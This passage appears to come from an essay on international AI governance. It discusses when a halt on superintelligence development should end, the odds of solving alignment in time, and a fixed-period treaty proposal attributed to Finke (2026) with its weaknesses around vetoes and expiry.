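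Requiring success at both kinds of work could make a halt much longer. If each had a 5% chance of being finished in any year, and progress on one didn't help the other, the chance of finishing alignment within twenty years would be 64%, but the chance of finishing both would be 41%. It makes sense to hold up development only for problems that people couldn't fix afterwards. Unemployment would cause great hardship, but a government could still change its policy after superintelligence arrived. A small group that controlled an aligned superintelligence might be impossible to remove. The conditions for ending the halt should therefore include limits on who can control superintelligence, but probably not a complete plan for the labour market.

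Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that countries agree to limit AI development for a fixed period and create a new organisation at the start. At the end of the period, the organisation would specify the conditions under which development could safely go ahead, and countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This sets a deadline for building the institution without requiring anyone to predict when alignment will be solved. The organisation could also base the safety conditions on several more years of evidence than the negotiators had.

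The arrangement is weakest when the fixed period ends. If the limits expired on that date, countries that disliked the new conditions could stall until they were free to resume. If the limits stayed in force until everyone accepted the conditions, a country that wanted a permanent ban could refuse to accept them. Negotiators could reduce both problems by extending the limits automatically and letting the organisation adopt its conditions without unanimous consent. The United States and China would probably resist giving up their vetoes, so negotiators should press them to do so before the halt begins, when neither country knows which will want to end it first.
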